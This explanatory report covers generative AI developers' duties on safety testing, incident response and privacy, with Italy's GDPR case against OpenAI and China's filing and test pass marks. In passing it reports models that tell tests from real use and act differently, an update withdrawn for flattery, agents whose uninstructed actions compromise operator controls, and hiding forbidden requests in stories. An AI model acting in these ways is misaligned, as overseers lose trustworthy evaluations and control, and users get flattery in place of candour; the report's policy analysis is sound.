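# What Generative AI Developers Must Do About Safety Testing, Emergencies and Incidents

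## What developers are expected to do, and who expects it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to requests. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, made it widely popular in late 2022, and governments soon began to ask what developers owe their users and the public. Most of the answers fall into five categories: a company should test its AI for safety, tell people how to use it, protect personal data, manage risks in an organised way, and have a plan for when something goes wrong.

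In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies put many of these expectations into one voluntary list, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its eleven actions, reproduced in TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, start with finding and reducing risks before and throughout release and continue with handling incidents and patterns of misuse afterwards.

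### Models, products and the companies behind them

Osprey, an invented company, trains a model called Osprey-1. The model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training on text from the web and elsewhere, that a computer can use to generate an answer to almost any message. Few members of the public could use it in that form, so Osprey builds a product on it, a chatbot named Pip. Pip has an app, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, filters that block certain requests and replies, a memory of earlier chats, and web search. Changing any of these parts can change how Pip behaves, even though Osprey-1 stays the same.

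Greenway, a pharmacy chain that is also fictional, pays Osprey for access to Osprey-1 and uses it to build an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. Osprey is the developer, the company that trains a model and makes it available (EU law uses the word "provider"). Greenway is a deployer, an organisation that uses or builds on someone else's model.

Neither company can see or fix everything. Osprey can retrain the model, but it may never learn that Greenway has connected it to prescription records. Greenway knows its customers and can switch the assistant off, but it can't repair the underlying model. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit reporting on a roundtable in Athens about serious AI incidents, included fragmented accountability among its main points. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and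 Technology (NIST), still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### The five kinds of duty

Safety testing starts before release. Osprey's staff send Osprey-1 many thousands of messages and score the replies. Some messages ask for help with a nerve agent or a computer virus, and others imitate a fourteen-year-old who wants to hurt herself. Osprey also hires outsiders for red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm, for instance by putting a forbidden request inside a story. Then it repeats the tests on Pip, because the filters and the memory may make the system more or less safe. Osprey publishes the results in a system card, the report that a developer releases with a model. Unless a law or a regulator sets the standard, Osprey decides what score is good enough. Several large developers write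 their thresholds down in advance in a safety framework.

Osprey writes its usage guidance for two audiences. People who chat with Pip get rules and warnings: no sexual images of real people, no fraud, a minimum age, and a plain statement that Pip can get medical facts wrong. Greenway gets documentation on the languages and subjects Osprey tested, the model's known weaknesses, and the uses the contract forbids. These rules have little force unless Osprey looks for and closes accounts that break them. Real developers publish some information about this enforcement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, releases figures on banned accounts and appeals. OpenAI regularly reports on the hackers and propaganda campaigns it has cut off.

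Osprey's privacy policy has to cover both the personal data in web pages it gathered for training, mostly from people who have never heard of Osprey, and the personal data users share with Pip, such as details of a divorce or a rash. In the policy, Osprey states what it keeps, why and for how long, who can read it, and whether it uses conversations to train the next model. It also explains how to object or ask for deletion. If Pip produces a false statement about a real person, Osprey can't correct it the way an online shop would correct a customer record, because no single entry in Osprey-1 holds the statement.

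The risk management system is the routine that connects all this work. Someone at Osprey keeps a list of what could go wrong. Each entry, such as "Pip gives a dangerous dose", includes an estimate of how likely and how bad that would be, the safeguard against it, and the name of the person responsible. Staff review the list when Osprey plans a new feature, such as voice, or when a complaint shows that an estimate was wrong. The list does little good unless someone who works on it has the power to delay a launch.

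An incident response plan is a written procedure for detecting, containing, investigating and reporting trouble, and for getting back to normal. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers, the Chinese company Z.ai reported an unusually complete set of arrangements:

- a threshold that triggers the plan, a named incident commander and a duty roster around the clock
- the ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within twelve hours, tested in the past year
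- the ability to restrict single functions, such as web browsing, also tested
- a live drill in the past year
- round-the-clock contacts at government agencies

OpenAI described its escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations in more general terms. These are the companies' own accounts. The Future Society was blunter about the field as a whole, under a report heading that reads "Response capacity exists on paper only". For Pip, a usable plan would at least name an engineer who can take the chatbot offline at any hour without first reaching the chief executive.

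### Why testing before release cannot settle safety

Pip accepts any sentence in dozens of languages, and each reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so Osprey can test only a tiny share of what users will type. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, found that evaluations before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The press release, which AAP published as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. A good score from such a model may show only how it behaves when tested.

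The product also changes after the tests. Osprey will retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions and add tools, perhaps every few weeks, and each change can make an earlier test result invalid. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after finding the new version overly flattering. Greenway also makes its own changes, which Osprey never tested.

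Agents are AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as sending emails, running code or buying things. A person may catch a bad answer from Pip before acting on it, but if Pip has access to a bank account, it may make a mistaken payment before anyone notices. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. About half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer. Testing an agent can also do damage, because the agent may reach a real system outside the test.

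Osprey would still be foolish to release Pip without testing it, because tests catch the failures that somebody thought to look for. Other failures show up only in use, and the duties that continue after release exist to deal with them.

### How a company responds to an incident

Most of the vocabulary for incidents comes from computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, even a single login. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, so a power cut counts. The term "cybersecurity incident" is narrower and covers only occurrences that, without lawful authority, endanger or are about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that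 violate or threaten to violate a law or security policy.

AI fits this only in part. Suppose that on 3 March Osprey updates its model, and both Pip and Greenway's assistant begin to overstate the dose of a painkiller for small children. Nobody has broken in, no data has leaked and the servers are running normally. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), therefore proposed two categories: attacks on an AI system, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of one. Osprey's wrong doses are in the second category, as a malfunction. The US government has since defined a "control incident", in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls, and a "near-miss", which could have become a control incident but did not. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), there was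 still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

The stages of a response are more settled. Nelson and colleagues recall that when NIST published the previous edition in 2012, companies could usually finish with an incident in a day or two and leave it to a separate team. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and it draws in executives, lawyers and press officers as well as engineers. Versions of the sequence differ in detail. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the standards agency and two US security agencies, has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.)

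Osprey prepares before 3 March by limiting what its systems can reach, keeping the previous model ready to run, opening a channel for outside complaints and holding drills. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to map their data flows, write down how a system fails, and work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking everything else.

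Osprey learns of the error on 24 March, when a Greenway pharmacist writes to report a doubled dose that Osprey's own monitoring missed. Staff check that the complaint is right and search for other conversations with the same error.

In the response stage, Osprey has to limit the harm and save the evidence at the same time. It goes back to the old model and blocks questions about doses while somebody copies the records. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer advising companies that use AI, warns in *Thought for the week* that prompts, outputs, an agent's memory and its history of tool use can disappear before anyone preserves them. Saving these records can conflict with Osprey's privacy policy if it has promised to delete chats quickly.

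Recovery means putting a repaired model back into service after checking that the fault is gone. Reporting means telling Greenway and its customers, any authority named in the law, and perhaps the public. Reporting is last on the list, but it often has to begin while engineers are still looking for the cause.

People easily confuse reporting an incident with responding to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body of leading developers, defines reporting as formally notifying an authority and response as containing and repairing the damage. The Forum warns governments not to assume that a reporting mandate can replace the capacity to respond. It is an interested party, but it is right, because Osprey could file a flawless report about a chatbot and still have no quick way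 to switch it off.

### When it happened, when it was found, when others heard

Osprey's incident has several dates that are easy to confuse. The wrong doses began on 3 March, and Osprey discovered them on 24 March. Suppose it told Greenway on 26 March and the authorities on 7 April. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) refers to "at least three different clocks" in such episodes.

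Osprey took 21 days to discover the problem because its monitoring was poor. The authorities heard two weeks after that, either because someone decided to wait or because nobody made a decision. Legal deadlines for reporting generally run from discovery, so a company that monitors its product poorly can meet every deadline and still leave people in danger for months. The Future Society's report also covers late detection, under the heading "Incidents are detected too late".

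The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines for incident reports that are too short for thorough analysis. A company that reports on the first day may well give the wrong cause. Sending a brief notice early and a fuller account later avoids most of that problem.

### Who can enforce a duty

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. If Osprey breaks one, it may have to pay a fine, sometimes a share of its worldwide revenue, and it may have to change or withdraw the product. Many statutes leave enforcement to a regulator or an attorney general, so a parent whose child received the wrong dose may have no right to sue under them. Statutes on AI risk are fairly new. According to CADE's summary of the International AI Safety Report, many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a formal requirement.

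A regulator's order applies to one company. A country's privacy authority might order Osprey to stop using the data of people there until the company fixes its policy, which in practice could mean switching Pip off in that country. Ignoring the order usually brings separate penalties, and the authority then has a simpler case to prove because it only needs to show that Osprey disobeyed.

Courts decide liability after harm has occurred. When the parent sues, a judge or jury decides whether Osprey took reasonable care or sold a defective product, even if no statute mentions chatbots. Osprey may have to hand over internal emails and test results during the case, and it may have to pay compensation. Hoefer points out that this creates a problem for incident reports, because a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone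 trying to prevent the next failure. When both a developer and a deployer are involved, the court also has to decide who pays. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the gap between tests and real use, along with the growing autonomy of agents, as factors that make disputes more likely and liability harder to allocate.

Nobody can fine Osprey for departing from a voluntary standard such as the G7 code or the NIST guidance, but Greenway can sue if it wrote the standard into the contract. A court may also treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

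A company's own promise is the weakest of the five in most places, though it can sometimes be enforced. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public statements mislead consumers, so Osprey takes a legal risk if it advertises tests that it never ran. Otherwise, a company that breaks a promise mostly just loses trust. The strength of a promise also depends on its wording. The Future of Life Institute set out what developers had said, as of November 2025, about warning governments of dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that "we will notify" a relevant US government entity if a model needed protections above a stated level. Google DeepMind wrote that "we aim to share" relevant information with authorities where that would help safety. An outsider could show that Anthropic had broken its promise, but would find it very hard to show that Google DeepMind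 had.

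## Italy's case against ChatGPT: privacy notices and data breaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, had applied for more than four years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It binds any company that offers a service to people in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere or the service is free. Each member state has an authority that can order changes, halt the use of data and impose fines. Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was the first to fine a generative AI company under the GDPR, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported. A Rome court has since annulled the fine, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

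### The leak and the 72-hour clock

On 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. The leak also exposed the names, email addresses, and last four digits and expiry dates of the payment cards of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, gives the fullest account. The cause was faulty code, not an attack. The code had duplicated some of the traffic and sent it to the wrong users' queues. The leak lasted from 1:00 to 10:00 a.m. Pacific time and involved 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in those hours. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy whose data might have leaked.

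Under the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it reports late, it must explain why. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The rule covers only personal data, and US state breach laws and the EU AI Act's incident reporting rules set their own deadlines.

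A user reported the fault to OpenAI at 7:50 Pacific time, which was 15:50 in Rome. If OpenAI became aware at that moment, it had until 15:50 Rome time on 23 March. It could have argued for a slightly later start, because under European regulators' guidance the time runs from when a company is reasonably certain a breach has happened, and one complaint may not be enough for that. The nearly seven hours of exposure before the complaint don't count towards the deadline.

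OpenAI did file a report on 23 March, but with the Irish regulator. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, which coordinates with the others. A company with no establishment in the EU answers to each national authority separately. OpenAI was about to open an Irish subsidiary, and it told the Garante it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the report on.

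The Garante, which had learned of the leak from the press, replied that the subsidiary did not yet exist on 23 March, so OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents were affected. The Garante was surely right, though it also rated the failure as minor. OpenAI had fixed the fault the same day, written to the users on 24 March and told at least one regulator on time.

### The block and the conditions for lifting it

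On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president used an emergency power to stop OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The leak had prompted the inquiry, but the order had much broader grounds. OpenAI had not properly notified the people whose data it had collected, and the Garante saw no legal basis for training on that data. Some of ChatGPT's answers about people were false. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but nothing kept younger children out.

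On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions, some of which overlap and share a row here.

| What the Garante ordered | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice about training, for users and non-users, and show it before sign-up | 30 April | Published one and linked it from the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Give users and non-users a way to object to training on their data | 30 April | Added online forms |
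| Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, and said it was still researching correction |
| Stop relying on the user contract as the legal basis for training; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users in Italy their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Asked for a date of birth or a declaration of age, refused under-13s, and let older teenagers in if they said a parent had agreed |
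| Propose a real age check | 31 May, working by 30 September | Hired Yoti, which estimates age from a selfie or checks a document or payment card |
| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran an interview and newspaper notices without agreeing them first |

OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the conditions due that month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy after a block of about four weeks. The block arguably did more for people's rights than the fine. OpenAI later confirmed to the Garante that non-users had no system for opting out of training until the regulator stepped in.

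The Garante wanted a campaign to inform the public because people who have never used ChatGPT have no reason to read OpenAI's website, yet OpenAI may have trained on their data. OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and offered to make a video with the regulator. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI called this a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department and only about five weeks. It then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante judged unlikely to reach enough people.

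### What the Garante found

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company use data for its own purposes as long as people's rights don't outweigh that interest, and people can object. It is the obvious choice for training on web data, because nobody could ask everyone mentioned in that data for consent. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

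A company must choose its legal basis for processing personal data before it starts, and be able to prove that it did. OpenAI's lawyers began the written assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had begun as a free research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had discovered it and begun using it as a service. The Garante replied that whether a company is offering a service depends on what the company does, not on who discovers it, and that OpenAI had put a free, easy product online for the whole world. On this point, the violation was OpenAI's failure to document its choice in time. The Garante left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on web data.

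Privacy notices must be concise, easy to find and in plain language, and if children use the service, they should be able to follow them. The notices must state which data the company uses for which purpose, and on what basis. In March 2023 OpenAI's policy was only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It listed purposes such as to "improve" the services and to "conduct research" without linking them to particular kinds of data, and it contained no information for non-users.

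OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices since 2016, and that a pop-up warned users that its trainers might review their conversations. The Garante welcomed the extra material but said it could not replace the privacy notice, since ordinary people had no reason to look through OpenAI's research papers. It also thought few readers would understand "improve" to mean training a new kind of AI on their conversations. This complaint seems reasonable, since many online services use the same word for fixing bugs.

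OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification and that it had added a system voluntarily. The Garante pointed to OpenAI's terms, which required a parent's permission for users under 18. Without checking ages, OpenAI couldn't show that its contracts with teenagers were valid, and the contract was its legal basis for running the service. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent because OpenAI had not relied on consent.

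OpenAI also asked for leniency. It had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, had not foreseen ChatGPT's success, and had received no complaints in the four months at issue. The Garante answered that a lack of resources doesn't excuse breaking the law, and that the violations had ended after four months only because it had intervened.

### The fine

The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The 15 million euros came to about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023. For the more serious violations the legal ceiling is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so OpenAI could have faced about 38 million. The Garante divided the total like this:

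- 9 million euros for the missing legal basis, the poor notice and the lack of age checks
- 5.68 million euros for failing to carry out the information campaign as ordered
- 320,000 euros for not reporting the leak to the Garante

OpenAI's fine for disobeying the order was almost eighteen times its fine for failing to report the breach. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign, this time for six months.

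According to ThePrint, OpenAI told reporters that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period and that the Garante's approach would damage the country's AI ambitions. The regulator said it had already taken OpenAI's cooperation into account. OpenAI's comparison is legally irrelevant because the GDPR ties the maximum fine to worldwide revenue. A cap based on local sales would have little effect on a company that gives its product away.

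### The court annuls the decision

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The court did not examine the other nine grounds.

The argument is about whether the Garante could still punish OpenAI after 15 February 2024, when the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's single establishment in the European Economic Area. By then the Garante had opened its case, lawfully in the court's view, but had not decided it. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by that date, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection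 Board, which brings together the national regulators. The opinion described the problem of changing establishments as "mainly" one of continuing violations.

The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that a pending case moves to the new lead authority at any time before a final decision. Otherwise a court would have to examine the violations in detail to decide which regulator could handle them. The judge also noted that other European authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

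This may leave no regulator in charge. Theodore Christakis, a law professor, and Giulio Monga, a data protection lawyer, write in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the central reasoning does not persuade them. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), they argue that the court took the case away from Italy without establishing that Ireland can punish conduct from before February 2024. They also argue that other companies could copy the sequence by launching from outside the EU, waiting for investigations, and then opening an office in a country of their choice before any investigation ends. That incentive exists even though nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI planned it that way. OpenAI incorporated the Irish company four days after the leak, long before the Garante brought charges.

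The annulment is a first-instance ruling by a single judge. PPC Land noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. The judgment does not remove national regulators' emergency powers, which the GDPR preserves separately, so a block like the one in 2023 remains possible.

The Garante has continued to fine AI companies. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, 158,000 euros, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report. The Garante criticised the company's privacy notice and its protection of minors, and said the company had assessed the privacy risks and appointed an EU representative late. Only companies with no establishment in the EU need such a representative, so the argument that worked for OpenAI would probably not help Character Technologies.

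### When a trained model counts as personal data

The court never reached the substance of the case, so the best guide to what the GDPR requires of developers is the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models. The Board adopted it at the Irish regulator's request in December 2024, three days before the Garante announced its fine. The opinion does not bind courts, but national regulators are likely to follow it.

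The Board first considered whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. OpenAI had told the Garante that its model is not a database and that the data should be regarded as "dematerialised" once training has broken text into small numbered units. The Board rejected this as a general rule. It accepts a model as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain some by asking it questions, is insignificant, given any means reasonably likely to be available. Regulators must check this case by case, and developers must keep evidence that their models meet the standard.

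The Board said developers can rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data, with conditions. The developer has to name a real and lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and then weigh that interest against those of the people affected. The weighing depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts on a public forum may expect strangers to read the post without expecting a company to train on it. Measures such as leaving out certain sites or giving people an easy way to object before training can change the result in the developer's favor.

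If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase the data set or even the model. Unlawful training can also cause problems for the developer's customers. A company like Greenway, the invented pharmacy chain that builds on Osprey's model, would be expected to make reasonable checks on how Osprey trained it.

### Why correction and erasure are hard

People can ask a company to give them a copy of the data it holds on them, correct anything false and, in many cases, erase the data. The company normally has a month to respond. Correcting or deleting accounts and saved chats is ordinary database work, but a trained model, like Osprey-1, has no single entry on a person to correct or delete.

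Suppose ChatGPT tells people that Maria Rossi, a dentist in Turin, has a conviction for fraud. There may be no web page that says so; the model may have combined a common name with somebody else's court case. OpenAI described two remedies to the Garante. Where possible, it trains the model further to correct the error, though the correction can fail when someone words the question differently. Otherwise, it filters the information out of ChatGPT's answers. The filter doesn't change the model, and it may also block accurate answers about other people called Maria Rossi.

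OpenAI handles erasure in a similar way, by withholding the data from answers and filtering it out of future training. A developer could remove the data's influence completely by retraining the model without the relevant pages, but nobody will do that for one request. Even retraining wouldn't help Rossi if no page contained the falsehood.

The Garante charged OpenAI with breaking the GDPR's accuracy rule, then passed the charge to Ireland's regulator because the problem was continuing. A task force of European regulators concluded in May 2024 that warnings about unreliable answers are useful but do not release a company from the duty to be accurate. OpenAI argued that no language model can be 100% accurate. Both are right, and the law allows for some error, since it asks for "all reasonable measures" to correct false data. Nobody has yet established authoritatively what that requires for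 a chatbot.

### A chatbot's privacy terms today

Anthropic's terms for its chatbot Claude, updated in August 2025, show how much privacy notices have improved since OpenAI's policy of March 2023. Users of the free and personal paid versions choose whether Anthropic may train on their new chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps that data for up to five years if they agree, or for 30 days, as before, if they refuse. It may keep conversations longer if its safety systems flag them for breaking the rules. The choice does not apply to business customers, whose data is covered by separate contracts.

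Users can refuse to have their chats used for training with one switch in the privacy settings, and Anthropic does not use deleted chats for future training. This is far clearer than "improve the services". However, the switch was already on when Anthropic asked existing users to choose. EU law does not accept a pre-selected box as consent, so training on chats under that default in Europe has to rely on legitimate interest. Users who change their minds later can keep new chats out of training but cannot withdraw data from a model that Anthropic has already trained.

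### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission wants to loosen several of these rules. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which was still a proposal when PPC Land described it in June 2026. The package would state explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI training, and would narrow the definition of personal data. It would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and require a report to the regulator only when the risk to people is high. OpenAI judged that the March 2023 leak did not carry a high risk, so by its own assessment it would not have had to tell any regulator under the proposed rule.

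## China's rules: tests before release and emergency plans

Developers in China have to deal with the regulator before launch, whereas Italy's regulator intervened four months after ChatGPT's launch. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the country's first comprehensive regulation of generative AI for the public. Standards and guides specify the details, including the number of test questions and the pass marks.

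### What the 2023 rules require

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or tools that a company builds only for its own staff. Osprey, the invented developer of the chatbot Pip, could let its engineers in Shanghai use Pip without a filing, but it would need to follow the Measures before offering Pip to the city's residents.

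A provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion" or "social mobilization" capabilities. These terms come from older internet rules and cover anything that could influence what large numbers of people think or do, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot.

The content rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values", which rules out inciting people to overthrow the state or divide the country, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same article of the rules also requires providers to avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect people's rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable. The provider bears the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so Osprey could not excuse a banned answer by saying that a model wrote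 it.

The other duties in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, according to an English translation in AGORA, resemble some of the conditions the Garante imposed on OpenAI. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground to train on personal information. They may collect only the personal information they need from users, and must handle users' requests to see, correct or delete it. They must also give the public an easy way to complain, publish their complaint procedure and time limits, and reply to complaints.

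A provider that finds illegal output must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise fix the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report that too. The Measures set no deadline in hours. They are a poor fit for Pip's wrong painkiller doses, because a false statement about medicine can be dangerous without being illegal.

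### From principles to pass marks

The Measures don't define how safe a model has to be. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical criteria in a technical document, TC260-003, available in English as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

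The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law just by departing from it. However, the committee wrote both documents to support the filing process, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow them. Some of the companies that have to pass the tests also helped write them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

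Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least another 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The 2025 standard applies these checks separately to text, images, sound and video.

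The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers. The bank covers 31 named risks, and the company updates it at least once a month. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The last two tests measure how often the model refuses to answer. The company needs one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and it tests the model on at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second test catches excessive refusal, since a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

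### A worked example

Suppose Osprey puts two versions of its model through the tests, using the smallest samples allowed. All the results are invented.

| Check | Pass mark | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 training items, read by people | At least 3,840 clean | 3,870: pass | Same data: pass |
| 10% of training data, checked by software | At least 98% clean | 98.6%: pass | Same data: pass |
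| 1,000 answers, marked by people | At least 900 safe | 928: pass | 915: pass |
| 1,000 answers, marked by software | At least 900 safe | 941: pass | 930: pass |
| 300 questions to refuse | At least 285 refused | 291: pass | 282: fail |
| 300 questions to answer | At most 15 refused | 24: fail | 9: pass |

The first version is too cautious and refuses 8% of the ordinary questions. Osprey trains it to answer more freely, and the second version then refuses only 94% of the questions it should refuse. Either failure makes the result for the model's output non-compliant under the 2025 standard. Osprey needs a third version that distinguishes the two groups of questions better, because making the model stricter or looser on all questions won't help.

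The 90% mark applies to the model's unprocessed output, so Osprey can't rely on Pip's filters to pass. That is a sensible rule for a model that other companies will build on. But it leaves the finished product less thoroughly tested, and some of Pip's failures could come from its memory or web search.

The 90% mark is also an average across all risks. A risk with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 would supply about ten of the 1,000 questions drawn. Osprey's model could get all of those wrong and lose only about one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but neither document sets one.

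The standard also requires Osprey to monitor what people send to the model after the tests, keep enough staff to watch the service, and repeat its safety assessment after important updates. Osprey must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material. TC260 set the trigger at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the company choose the number and announce it. People must be able to switch off training on what they type, and if the switch is in a menu, it should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

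### How filing works

Under TC260's document, Osprey can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It must give a result for every provision, with evidence, and explain any failure. If Osprey runs the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part must sign the report, although one person may sign in two roles. Osprey may report that it meets only some of the requirements, as long as it describes its plan for meeting the rest.

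Osprey then applies to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews the file before the national regulator does. Officials can put their own questions to the model, so writing an easy question bank would be risky. If the regulator accepts the filing, the service gets a number that Osprey must display to users. Although the law calls this a filing rather than a licence, a company can't lawfully launch without it.

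Greenway, the invented pharmacy chain that builds on Osprey's model, can register with the provincial office instead of going through the whole filing process if it simply connects to a filed model. TC260's 2024 document allowed companies to build only on filed foundation models, so Greenway had good reason to check the status of Osprey's model first.

By the CAC's count, 346 services had completed the filing by the end of March 2025, and the total passed 600 that autumn. So the process hasn't kept Chinese companies from releasing chatbots, though the count doesn't show how many applicants gave up or had to retrain their models. The translators of the 2025 standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think it's unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are when competition is fierce and companies release new models so quickly.

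### How much of the test is political

One objection to these tests is that they mostly measure whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. Zhang and colleagues cite an Asia Society analysis that ranks information control as the Chinese government's main concern in regulating AI. The list of 31 risks partly supports this objection.

Eight of the risks come under "socialist core values". Three of those are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the state, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. Developers elsewhere also restrict some of the others, such as terrorism and pornography. "False and harmful information" could cover a fake cancer cure or an unwelcome news report. Of the remaining 23 risks, nine concern discrimination, five concern business wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern harm to other people, including their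 health and privacy. The last two apply to sensitive services such as medicine: seriously inaccurate answers, such as Pip's wrong doses, and unhelpful answers.

The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, of which 150 are on the three plainly political risks. The company can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions needed to reach the minimum of 2,000. A nervous company might well make them political, since a bad answer on politics would cause it the most trouble.

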